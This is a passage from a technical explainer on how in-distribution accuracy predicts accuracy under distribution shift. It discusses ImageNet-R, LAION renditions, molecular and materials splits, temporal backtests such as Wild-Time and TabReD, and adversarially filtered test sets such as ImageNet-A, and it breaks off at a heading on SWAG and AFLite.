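In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on both sets broadly rose with ImageNet accuracy, but some models did far better than this trend predicted. On ImageNet-R, effective robustness reached 29.1 points for one model trained on extra data, but was near or below zero for other models trained on extra data. They cautioned that the extra data might include renditions.

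Some models trained only on ImageNet also rose above the line. One model trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training) had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R. This may be partly because adversarial training sharply reduces texture bias, as *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* found. DeepAugment, which distorts training images, gave 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when combined with a related method, but no effective robustness on ObjectNet. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) likewise reports that varied image distortions helped on renditions but did little for changes in geography. Relying less on texture seems to help when texture changes, but not under every shift.

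*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether web-trained models are accurate on renditions because they saw renditions in training. The researchers started with about 200 million captioned images from LAION, a collection gathered from the web. They trained classifiers on hand-labeled examples to separate photographs from renditions, and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images selected for each group belonged there. At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet.

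They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images, and scored them on test sets after removing images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On renditions, the model trained only on photographs was 45% as accurate as the model trained on the random sample. The drop in accuracy was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On the original test sets, which included some photographs among the renditions, the photograph-only model appeared to be 54% as accurate.

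The second row is the most convincing evidence. The photograph-only set also excludes many ambiguous images, so comparing it only with the random sample wouldn't isolate the effect of renditions. Replacing some photographs with renditions restored the lost accuracy without changing the size of the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used only one fairly small network design, though they cite earlier evidence that training data affects effective robustness more than design does.

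The experiment also explains why models that have seen the shifted style leave the common line. For a model trained only on photographs, accuracy on sketches depends on how much of what it learned from photographs still applies. A model also trained on sketches has learned how outlines relate to labels, and its accuracy on photographs doesn't measure that knowledge. In the table, adding renditions to the training data changes accuracy on photographs by less than 1 point but raises accuracy on renditions by 23 points, so the model moves almost straight up on a scatter plot.

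Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that for models trained on the same kind of data, accuracy on renditions still follows a line when plotted against accuracy on photographs, but the line's height depends on the data. So if nobody knows what a web-trained model was trained on, its accuracy on photographs isn't enough to tell which line applies.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

To test whether a missing cue explains a weak trend, one can remove that cue from in-distribution images and compare the effect with the models' results on the shifted data:

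1. List the cues that the shift takes away, and note whether a constant, noise or a misleading value replaces each one.
2. Make a copy of the in-distribution test set for each cue, with only that cue suppressed in the same way.
3. Make a control copy with similar editing that leaves the cue's information intact, such as an object pasted onto another background from its own class.
4. Measure each model's drop in accuracy from the control copy to the suppressed copy.
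5. Fit the accuracy trend on labeled shifted data and calculate each model's distance from the line.
6. Test whether models with larger drops lie lower, among models of similar in-distribution accuracy.

The list of cues to suppress should suit the task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 models relied most on local shape in everyday photographs, while models for medical images depended more on color and models for satellite images more on texture. If the shift suppresses several cues at once, it is worth testing them together too, because texture may matter little while color is available but much more once color is gone.

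Suppose the models' distances from the line have a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of −0.8 with their drops. The drops then account for 64% of the variance in distance, and using them in the prediction reduces its typical error from 4 points to 2.4. If the correlation is near zero, either the models rely on the cue to a similar degree or something else causes the scatter. Drops that vary no more than expected from sampling error would support the first explanation.

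Testing many cues on few models can produce a false explanation. With 20 models and five unrelated cues, a regression would on average explain about 26% of the variance by chance. The relationship should therefore also hold for models left out of the fit.

Taori and colleagues carried out a version of the last step for ObjectNet. They fitted a trend line for each artificial change to the images and compared the models' distances from that line with their distances from the ObjectNet line. The correlation was 0.17 for grayscale images and 0.24 for stylized images, so neither change explains more than 6% of the variation in distance from the ObjectNet line. This is unsurprising, since ObjectNet mainly changes the scene and leaves color and texture in place.

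Image preparation can also change the answer. For Gaussian blur, the correlation was 0.40 with blurred images stored on disk but −0.07 with images blurred in memory. Researchers should therefore resize, compress and store every copy of the test set in the same way.

Even a suitable cue may explain only part of the scatter. Gavrikov and Keuper found only a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on sketches, renditions and stylized images among models without adversarial training. For adversarially trained models, accuracy was highest at an intermediate shape bias and fell on either side, so a linear fit would miss the relationship. Plotting distance from the line against the drop separately for each group of models would show such a curve.

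## Allowing for the size of the shift

Suppose the tree-naming app from the earlier example was trained on photographs taken in June and August. Photographs from July fall between the training examples, and models that recognize leaves well in June should also do so in July. Photographs from January lie beyond the training examples, and recognizing leaves helps little with bare branches. Both are covariate shifts, but accuracy in January depends on how each model extends what it learned to pictures unlike those it was trained on, which in-distribution accuracy doesn't measure. The accuracy trend can therefore hold under a small shift and fail under a large shift of the same kind.

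### How the line flattens

In the theorem by Miller and colleagues, the probit slope falls as the shift weakens the signal or adds noise. Mania and Sra's limit on how far models can lie from a line increases as the shift grows. A growing shift can therefore flatten the line, scatter models farther from it, or both. The table shows the effect of flattening alone, for a probit line through the origin.

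| Probit slope | Shifted accuracy of a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy of a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 77.6% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 66.3% | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 53.4% | 56.5% |

At a slope of 0.5, the better model loses more than 15 points of accuracy but is still 13 points ahead. At 0.1, its lead is only about 3 points, and sampling error can hide the ranking. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the two models' errors are independent, the better one comes out ahead in about 92% of such tests. A model with 85% in-distribution accuracy would beat the one with 80% in only about 64% of them. Choosing the wrong model at that slope lowers accuracy only slightly, but only because every model is close to chance.

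### Molecules held out at increasing distances

A study can isolate the effect of distance by keeping the task fixed and changing only which examples are held out. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, did this for eight datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule blocks a liver enzyme or causes mutations. They compared 14 types of model: three classical methods, five graph neural networks (which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds) and six pretrained graph networks. Their main score was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one.

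They divided each dataset at random and in ten other ways. A scaffold split, the usual choice in chemistry, holds out molecules whose ring framework doesn't occur in the training data. Cluster splits hold out whole groups of similar molecules. For five of the splits, the table gives the correlation between in-distribution and shifted ROC-AUC, and the median distance from test molecules to their five nearest training molecules. A distance of 0 means two molecules have identical structural fragments, and 1 means they have none in common.

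| Split | Distance | Correlation, classical methods | Correlation, graph networks | Correlation, pretrained graph networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.577 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Scaffold | 0.610 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Scaffold, ignoring atom and bond types | 0.614 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| K-means clusters | – | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lo-Hi (no test molecule closely resembles a training molecule) | 0.714 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

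The correlation falls steeply when the test molecules have no close relatives in the training data. But like the TableShift correlation, each figure pools datasets of different difficulty. The published average scores for each dataset contain no information about which model is better, yet they give correlations close to those in the table. Across the eight datasets, the correlation between average in-distribution and shifted scores is 0.99 under the scaffold split and only about 0.22 under Lo-Hi.

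Within single datasets, the evidence is less clear. Fooladi and colleagues used a split designed to make the test molecules as dissimilar as possible, and found a positive correlation for the mutation data, almost none for one liver enzyme and a negative one for another. They warn that each plot has only 30 to 60 points per group of models. The in-distribution scores also cover a narrow range, on average 0.06 for classical methods and 0.16 for pretrained networks, so noise could produce much of the variation. The study is good evidence that in-distribution scores predict scores on distant molecules poorly, but it doesn't measure how quickly the slope falls within one task.

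*ChemTorch*, a software framework for predicting the properties of chemical reactions, provides a counterexample. Four models of different designs kept the same ranking on every split it tested. This result is compatible with a falling slope, because models that are far apart in accuracy can keep their order even when the slope flattens considerably.

The scaffold split also shows that a split's name is a poor guide to how far the test data are from the training data. In the data that Fooladi and colleagues used, each scaffold had only 1.93 molecules on average. Holding out a scaffold therefore removes one or two molecules and leaves many similar ones in the training set. Companies often work with large series of closely related molecules, so holding out a scaffold from their data removes much more. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) found that on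 data from the drug companies Amgen and Novartis, scaffold-split scores were on average closer than random-split scores to scores on later molecules, though the results were noisy.

### Materials between and beyond the training data

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether held-out data lie between or beyond the training examples. They trained five types of model to predict the formation energy of crystals, a measure of how stable a compound is. Each of more than 700 tasks held out one group of materials, such as all compounds containing magnesium or all crystals with a certain symmetry.

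Most of these tasks were easy. To find out why, Li and colleagues placed the materials on a two-dimensional map where materials with similar internal representations lie close together. They counted a test material as covered if enough training materials lay nearby. By this measure, the training data covered 76% of the magnesium compounds in one database but only 13% of the oxygen compounds. The model's predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in formation energy among the covered oxygen compounds, but almost none among the rest.

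The models' ranking also depended on which materials Li and colleagues held out. When they held out crystal symmetries, the ranking closely followed the in-distribution ranking. But when they held out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, the random forest was the best or second-best model, although it had the largest in-distribution error of the five models on the same database.

On these hard tasks, longer training or more data could even increase the error on the held-out materials. With fluorine held out, one model's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while its in-distribution error kept falling. With hydrogen held out, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. By contrast, more data reduced the error on crystals with five or more elements, where the training data covered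 92% of the crystals.

All of these are covariate shifts, because physics determines the energy of each compound whether or not it is in the training data. Li and colleagues traced the failures on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen mainly to chemistry, in that what the models learned about composition and energy in other compounds doesn't carry over. But much of the error was a consistent bias. In the hydrogen task, the best in-distribution model overestimated the energies, but its predictions still correlated with the true values at 0.7. A few labeled hydrogen compounds might be enough to correct much of that bias.

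### Straight, bent and V-shaped trends in language tasks

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS, the benchmark that includes the toxicity datasets described earlier, to compare the shape of the trend across tasks. BOSS has five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted ones. They varied the models' size, the length of training, the number of training examples and the number of weights they adjusted. The similarity scores in the table measure how close two datasets are in the average meaning of their texts, as another language model represents it. A score of 100 means the averages are identical.

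| Task | Trend | Similarity of the three shifted datasets to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Straight | 25, 34, 57 |
| Named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and so on) | Straight | 42, 46, 74 |
| Toxicity detection | Straight for two datasets, falling for the third | 62, 69 (straight); 95 (falling) |
| Extractive question answering (picking the answer out of a text) | Bent, rising slowly and then faster | 52, 69, 96 |
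| Natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) | V-shaped, falling and then rising | 4, 16, 85 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the bent and V-shaped trends arise when models first learn spurious cues and only later learn the task itself. In natural language inference, one such cue is how many words the two sentences share. This explanation fits the curves that Liang and colleagues found in image datasets with a spurious cue.

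A dataset's distance from the training data doesn't explain the shape of its trend. The sentiment datasets are quite dissimilar to their training data but have straight trends. The least similar question-answering dataset has the mildest bend. AdvCivil, the most similar toxicity dataset, has the falling trend. Its creators added typos and distracting sentences to comments like those in the training data, which changes the average meaning very little but can disrupt the cues that models use. The similarity scores aren't strictly comparable across tasks, because Yuan and colleagues used a different language model to measure similarity for natural language inference.

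The shapes are also somewhat uncertain. Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines. Each sentiment trend they classify as straight consists of two straight lines, with the steeper one for the larger models. On ANLI, a natural language inference dataset, accuracy stayed between roughly 28% and 38%, and guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, so its V shape reflects small differences between models that perform near chance. Several of the datasets, including ANLI and AdvCivil, also contain examples that people or programs designed to fool a model, and such examples can bend a trend by themselves.

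### Why measures of distance disagree

Measures of distance compare different properties of the data, so they can rank the same splits differently. Fooladi and colleagues used one measure that counts the structural fragments molecules share and another that compares whole molecules as networks of atoms and bonds. Lo-Hi was the most distant split by the first measure, while a split that trains on light molecules and tests on heavy ones was the most distant by the second. Across all the splits, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.62. The models' loss of ROC-AUC had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the fragment measure and about 0.7 with the network measure.

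A distance also doesn't capture the direction of a shift. Models in the same study lost more when they trained on heavy molecules and tested on light ones than the other way around, even though the easier direction was the most distant split by the network measure.

Whether a test set lies between a model's training examples or beyond them also depends on how the model represents its inputs. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested represent an element by properties such as its electronegativity, so a held-out element can lie between elements the model has seen. Their language model, LLM-Prop, takes the element's symbol as text, and a new symbol has no built-in relation to the others. Li and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why LLM-Prop, which did well in-distribution, was the worst model in most of the tasks with a held-out element.

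Distance can also refer to the output. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for molecular properties, holds out the molecules with the rarest property values, usually the very high and very low ones, though these molecules may look much like the training data. Two measures can disagree even for one model and one split. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), models that generate molecules had only about 2% higher loss on a scaffold split than on a random one, but the molecules they generated contained almost none of the held-out scaffolds.

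For images, the usual measure of a shift's size is the severity of an artificial corruption, but severity alone can mislead. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) added noise to CIFAR-10 images at ten levels and varied the size of the corrupted area. The error rate hardly changed from the weakest noise to the strongest when the area was small, but performance fell sharply and sometimes collapsed when it was large. The experiment used a single method that adapts a model during testing, so it shows how severity and area combine but not what happens to the trend across models.

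No measure of distance between inputs can be used to identify the kind of shift. The distance is zero when new annotators relabel the same photographs, and it may be small when a cue's correlation with the label reverses. Distance is therefore most useful for comparing shifts of the same kind.

### Plotting the slope against distance

A developer can use the data at hand to estimate how far the trend extends:

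1. Choose a distance measure that suits the models, such as the average distance from a test example to its five nearest training examples.
2. Set aside a random in-distribution test set, and hold out several whole clusters of similar examples from training.
3. Sort the held-out examples by their distance from the remaining training data and divide them into four or five bands of equal size, with the same class proportions in each.
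4. Train a varied set of models on the remaining data, and measure each model's accuracy on the in-distribution test set and on every band.
5. Fit a probit line for each band, and plot its slope, with a 95% confidence interval, against the band's median distance.
6. Mark the distance beyond which the interval includes zero.
7. Measure the distance of the new, unlabeled inputs in the same way and find their place on the plot.

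All the bands share one training set, so only the test examples change between them. Repeating the procedure with other clusters held out shows whether the result depends on one unusual cluster. If the developer instead makes a new split for each distance, the training sets should be the same size. The class proportions should also be similar, so Fooladi and colleagues generated up to 100 candidate splits and kept those in which the share of active molecules differed least between the training and test sets. They couldn't do this for Lo-Hi, which always gives the same split.

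Even a standard split may not put the test data far from the training data, so the distance should be measured. *Trust Beyond Accuracy*, a study of polymers, found that 26% of its materials had no ring framework and that 79% of its scaffold groups contained a single material. It therefore judged the difficulty of its splits by how similar the test materials were to the training data. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) supplements the standard scaffold test with one that holds out molecules from sparsely populated regions of the data, chosen without using their labels. Splitting by date doesn't guarantee distance either, because chemists often publish on one series of molecules for a decade, as *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) points out.

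The marked distance depends on the number of models as well as on the shift. Suppose there are 20 independent models whose in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the probit scale, so about two thirds of them fall between 84% and 94%. If the points typically lie 0.1 from the line, the slope has a margin of error of about ±0.16. A slope of 0.5 is clearly positive, but a slope of 0.1 has an interval from −0.06 to 0.26, and more models or larger test bands might show that this slope is positive too. An interval that includes zero therefore means this set of models can't establish a trend at that distance, and the width of the interval shows how large a slope could have gone undetected.

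The plot gives no estimate for new inputs beyond the farthest band, and extending the curve to reach them would be a guess. Even within the plotted range, the result applies only to shifts like those between the held-out clusters and the training data. AdvCivil would have looked safe on such a plot because it is so close to its training data. A developer therefore also needs the separate checks for changed labels and reversed cues.

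## Judging future accuracy from past data

Later data usually differ from a model's training data in several ways at once. Suppose a program assigns research papers to fields by their titles. Titles begin to mention new methods, which is a covariate shift. One field grows faster than the others, which changes the class proportions. Some phrases also become associated with different fields, which is a concept shift. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "neural network attack", which was once mainly a computer-security phrase but became more common in machine learning.

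The checks described so far can help separate these changes, but many of them need labeled data from the new period. If the existing data have dates, a developer can also simulate future use by training models on data up to a past date and testing them on later data. The developer should measure both how much accuracy falls and whether the models keep their ranking, because the ranking can survive a large fall or change after a small one.

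### Falls and rankings in Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues compared standard training with 10 to 12 other methods on six tasks. The table gives the scores for standard training. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation between in-distribution and later scores across all the methods, based on the published averages. The correlation is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on both scores.

| Task | Training years | Later years | In-distribution score | Later score | Rank correlation |
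|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 0.28 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 0.75 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 0.61 |
| Death in hospital (ROC-AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9% | 72.9% | −0.14 |
| News topic from headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 0.67 |
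| Research field from paper title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 0.28 |

The drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-distribution score, although the abstract gives an average of 20%. These drops are probably larger than usual, because Yao and colleagues chose for each task the cut-off date that produced the largest drop. They also left out a rainfall task on which they saw no clear effect of time.

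The size of the drop in accuracy poorly predicts how much the ranking of methods will change. Standard training lost 9.0 points on news headlines and 7.8 on paper titles, but the ranking changed much less on the headlines. The two best methods in-distribution were also the two best on later headlines, though in reverse order.

On paper titles, much of the reordering came from four methods that train on the data in order of time, which gives the latest years more influence. Standard training had the highest in-distribution accuracy, 53.8%, while these four had 51.3% to 51.6%. On later papers, the four scored 50.2% to 50.4% and standard training only 45.9%. But giving recent data more influence isn't a reliable remedy, because the same four methods were the worst at predicting later deaths in hospital, with an ROC-AUC of 62% to 63%, while every other method scored at least 69%.

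For satellite images, in-distribution accuracy predicted later accuracy better than the rank correlation of 0.75 suggests. The five best methods kept the same order, and the other eight were within 1.1 points of each other in-distribution. The ordinary correlation between the two accuracies is 0.99, which fits the tight trend Miller and colleagues found on a similar split.

The low correlations are harder to interpret. The methods' in-distribution scores spanned only 2.2 points for hospital deaths and 3.0 for yearbook portraits, so a trend would have been hard to detect in these tasks. With 11 methods, even the rank correlation of 0.61 for readmission has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.9. All the methods for a task also used the same network design, so the table can't show whether models of different designs would keep their ranking under shift.

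### How random splits leak the future

Many studies split their data at random rather than by date. The training set then includes examples from the same period as the test set, so the test doesn't measure the effect of time. Yao and colleagues estimated this effect by adding examples from the later years to the training data and testing on the same later data as before. Accuracy on headlines rose from 70.4% to 78.1%, and ROC-AUC for hospital deaths rose from 72.9% to 91.0%. A developer who relied on a random split of the headlines would therefore expect about 78% accuracy but get about 70% in use. Accuracy on readmission instead fell from 61.3% to 57.2%, but those results varied by several points between random seeds.

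A random split can also inflate the in-distribution score by placing near-copies of test examples in the training data, as happened with the bursts of photos in the first version of iWildCam-WILDS. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset for predicting the number of rental bikes in use from the time and the weather. A random split lets a model learn from examples recorded just before and after the one it must predict, but in use it would have only the earlier ones. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem with computing jobs, where the same users, groups and applications appear on both sides of a random split. When tested on a later period, its tuned model explained only 24% of the variation in running time.

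This leakage can change the ranking of models as well as the accuracy trend, because some models gain more from it than others. A retrieval model bases its prediction for a new example on the labels of the most similar training examples, so it benefits directly from near-copies. Models that combine decision trees, such as XGBoost, may also benefit.

Rubachev and colleagues tested this on eight tables from industry, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. They made three random splits and three time-based splits of the same size, and trained four types of model with 15 random seeds each. XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks shrank on six of the eight tables when the test data came from a later period. TabR, a retrieval model, did better than a plain neural network on two tables with random splits, but slightly worse on the benchmark's standard time split. Rubachev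 and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may exploit leakage across time, though it could also be less robust to drift. They show the comparison only as a graph, and four types of model would be too few for a precise rank correlation.

The average effect of leakage across time may be small. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random splits with splits that always test on later data, using training sets of equal size. On 14 tables with genuine dates, random splits raised ROC-AUC by 0.023 on average, with an increase on 57% of the tables. A difference of that size can still reorder models that score almost the same. Many public datasets have no dates, so it is often impossible to check them for leakage across time. Rubachev and colleagues found 53 datasets in earlier benchmarks that might drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-based split.

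Random splits can still be useful for choosing when to stop training. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the later test set of each TabReD table fixed and changed only how they split the earlier data into training and validation sets. A random split improved test scores by 2.17% on average, compared with validating on the most recent of the earlier data. They attribute the gain partly to training on more recent examples. Training on the most recent of the earlier data and validating on the oldest worked equally well, and the results varied much less between runs.

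In Cai and Ye's table, a plain neural network gained 4.3% from random validation, while the two retrieval models gained 2.0% and 2.5%. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that retrieval models gained most. Cai and Ye measured these gains on data from after the training period, so the gains are different from the inflation caused by a random test split.

### Backtesting on several cut-off dates

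A test on past data with a past cut-off date is called a backtest. A single cut-off may happen to precede an unusually quiet or turbulent period. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that one split per dataset is enough to rank models across a whole benchmark, but that the order on individual datasets becomes noticeably less stable with fewer splits. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which scored 12 forecasting models in four consecutive weeks, the lead alternated among four of them. A developer usually has only one dataset, so the backtest should cover several dates:

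1. Choose several past cut-off dates, including some before periods of rapid change.
2. At each date, train every candidate model using only information that was available then.
3. Measure in-distribution accuracy on whole days, customers or other natural groups held out from the training period, to keep near-copies out of the training data.
4. Measure each model's accuracy on every later period separately.
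5. For each cut-off and each gap between training and testing, record the fall in accuracy and the rank correlation between in-distribution and later accuracy.
6. Plot both against the length of the gap, and show the worst result as well as the average.

*Drift Happens* (2026) uses a similar method on the yearbook portraits. For each time gap, it averages accuracy over all the cut-offs, which separates the effect of elapsed time from the difficulty of any one period. It also ranks the models at each of four cut-offs from 1905 to 2012.

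The averages for long gaps use fewer results. With ten years of data and cut-offs after years five to nine, there are five results for a one-year gap but one for a five-year gap, which comes from the earliest cut-off. If models trained on the early data were unusually poor, the five-year result would make the effect of time look too large. Comparing short and long gaps from the same cut-off avoids this problem. Several cut-offs also share the same test years, so five results provide less evidence than five independent tests.

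Noise can also lower the rank correlation even when nothing has changed. Ranking the models on two random halves of the in-distribution test set shows by how much. If the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 one year later is weak evidence that the order changed over time. The halves should be about as large as the later test sets, because smaller sets give noisier rankings.

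A longer gap between training and test data doesn't always mean lower accuracy. In Wild-Time, models were more accurate on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although all the models had trained on portraits from before 1970. Rubachev and colleagues found that errors in predicting loan defaults fell over time, possibly because the outcomes themselves became easier to predict. *Time Matters* (2024), a study of biomedical language models, found that elapsed time was not the deciding factor in how much performance fell, and that differences between the texts tracked the drop more closely on two of its three tasks. It is therefore worth recording both the length of the gap and a measure of how much the inputs changed.

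Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how well they hold up over time. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) compared six methods trained on satellite images up to successive years, and found that two held up better than others with similar accuracy. Developers should therefore choose a model by its results over the period they plan to use it without retraining, whether that is one year or five.

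Benchmarks built from dated web data mainly test this kind of retraining. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) sorts captioned images by collection date and tests vision-language models on tasks that change over time. It mainly compares ways of updating a model with limited compute, using a model retrained from scratch on all the data as the reference. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a similar benchmark for training language models. These benchmarks address how to keep a model current. A backtest of the ranking instead shows how long a choice made today is likely to remain good.

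### When an abrupt event makes the backtest obsolete

A backtest is informative only about the kinds of change that occurred during the years it covers. A hospital that ran one at the end of 2019 could have used many cut-off dates, but the data after each of them would not have included COVID-19. A high rank correlation at every gap would have shown that the ranking held under ordinary drift, but would not have shown whether it would hold in a pandemic.

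*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* tested several types of model that predict death after surgery, and all of them became significantly worse during the pandemic. The best models during the pandemic mostly used different variables than the best earlier models of the same type, or gave them different importance, which suggests that the best earlier model was often no longer the best. Training only on the most recent data didn't make the models more robust.

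The same event can also affect similar tasks very differently. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested conformal prediction on eight supply-chain tasks. This method outputs a set of labels meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated the sets on data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later data. The share of sets containing the correct label fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77.1 on another. Standard drift detectors flagged all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost uncorrelated with the size of the drop.

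Lee notes that the link Miller and colleagues found between in-distribution and shifted accuracy doesn't hold for this measure. But calibration keeps the share close to 90% at the start, so there is little initial variation to predict later differences from. The study also compares different tasks rather than different models for one task. And the pandemic may not have caused all of the loss, because some models relied on transaction numbers, which rarely recur in later data anyway. The study is therefore better evidence that detecting a change doesn't reveal its consequences than that the pandemic broke the link between in-distribution and shifted accuracy.

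Wild-Time also excludes abrupt changes, because Yao and colleagues wanted gradual ones. They left out a task on predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets because performance fell suddenly in 2017, the first year after the training data. The correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was 0.36 on the later years, compared with 0.72 when the training data included examples from those years. The benchmark's rank correlations therefore provide little evidence about sudden shifts.

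After an abrupt event, the developer needs new labels to find out whether the old ranking of models still holds. Suppose two models differ in accuracy by 3 points, and on 10% of examples one is right and the other is wrong. With 1,000 newly labeled examples, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so the sample would usually identify the better model.

Backtesting can resume once enough data from the new period are available, but the first results may not hold later. *MedML* predicted which children with COVID-19 would need hospital care. It trained models on six months of data, tested them on the next three, and then moved both windows forward three months. Its own model led in every period except the earliest, from July to December 2020. A developer who chose the leading model from those first months alone would have picked one that *MedML*'s model later outperformed.

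## Reading scores on test sets filtered against a model

Some benchmark designers make a test harder by running an existing model, the reference model, on a pool of candidate examples and keeping only those it gets wrong. This is called adversarial filtering. The resulting shift depends on a model's errors, unlike a shift caused by a pandemic or a new camera, so theory that assumes the shift is unrelated to the models doesn't apply. The filtering itself bends the trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy.

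### Where the bend comes from

Suppose the reference model is right on a share *r* of the pool. The filtered set is the remaining 1 − *r*. If another model is right and the reference model wrong on a share *d* of the pool, then

filtered accuracy = *d* / (1 − *r*).

For a model weaker than the reference model, *d* is the dominance probability. If the models are perfectly ordered, *d* is zero for every weaker model, so all of them score 0. In that case, a stronger model with accuracy *a* on the pool also answers correctly every example the reference model does, so *d* = *a* − *r* and its filtered accuracy is (*a* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). If the models' errors are independent, *d* = *a*(1 − *r*), so each model's filtered accuracy equals its original accuracy and there is no bend. The table shows filtered accuracy for *r* = 76%.

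| Accuracy on the pool | Perfectly ordered models | Dominance probability of 5% | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| 76% (a retrained copy of the reference model) | 0% | 21% | 76% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 80% |
| 88% | 50% | 71% | 88% |

For ordered models, accuracy on the filtered set stays flat until pool accuracy reaches the reference model's, then rises by 1/(1 − *r*), or 4.2 points, for each further point of pool accuracy. Real models lie between the extremes. Most pairs of ImageNet models that Mania and Sra studied had a dominance probability below 5%, which limits a model weaker than the reference to about 21% on the filtered set.

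The reference model scores 0% in every case. In the third column, its retrained copy scores 21%, although the two models are equally accurate on the pool.

Readers can also mistake the bend for robustness. If someone fits the trend to ordered models below the bend, the model at 88% appears to have an effective robustness of 50 points, all of it due to the filtering. A probit axis doesn't help, because an accuracy of 0 has no finite value on that scale.

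For models above the bend, filtering reduces the number of examples needed to measure accuracy precisely. With 1,000 filtered examples, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the models are ordered, this corresponds to 0.4 points on the pool. Measuring 88% accuracy that precisely would take about 7,000 unfiltered examples.

### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A, the best-known filtered image set, from photographs on iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They ran two reference models, both versions of ResNet-50, on ten crops of every image. They removed an image if either model classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one misclassification could appear, and picked clear images by hand. Of the 81,413 dragonfly images they started with, 8,925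 remained after the models' filter and 1,452 after the limit on repeated misclassifications, and the researchers chose 80 of those.

The final set has 7,500 images from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, and the much older AlexNet scored 1.8%. These scores are far below the 21% that a 5% dominance probability would allow, probably because the strict rule also removed images that the reference models only narrowly got wrong. Stronger designs did better. Res2Net-152 scored 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a different type of network, scored 28.2%.

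Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. The trend bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A, while above the bend each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues set the exact position of the bend by fitting separate lines on either side of ResNet-50's accuracy, but the near-chance scores below it don't depend on that choice.

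ResNet-50's accuracy across all ImageNet classes is 76%, which gives a slope of 4.2 in the formula. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on ImageNet-A's 200 classes, and *r* = 90% gives a slope of 10. The agreement with the measured slope is only rough evidence for the formula, because ImageNet-A's images come from different sources than ImageNet's, and people chose among them.

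The steep slope also means that a training technique could raise a model's ImageNet-A score just by slightly improving its ordinary accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that altering the training images in various ways raised ResNet-50's score by at most about 5 points, and concluded that such techniques hardly help. ResNet-50 is at the bend, where a gain of about 0.6 points in ordinary accuracy could add 5 points on ImageNet-A, so even these small gains may not be evidence of robustness.

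### From SWAG to AFLite

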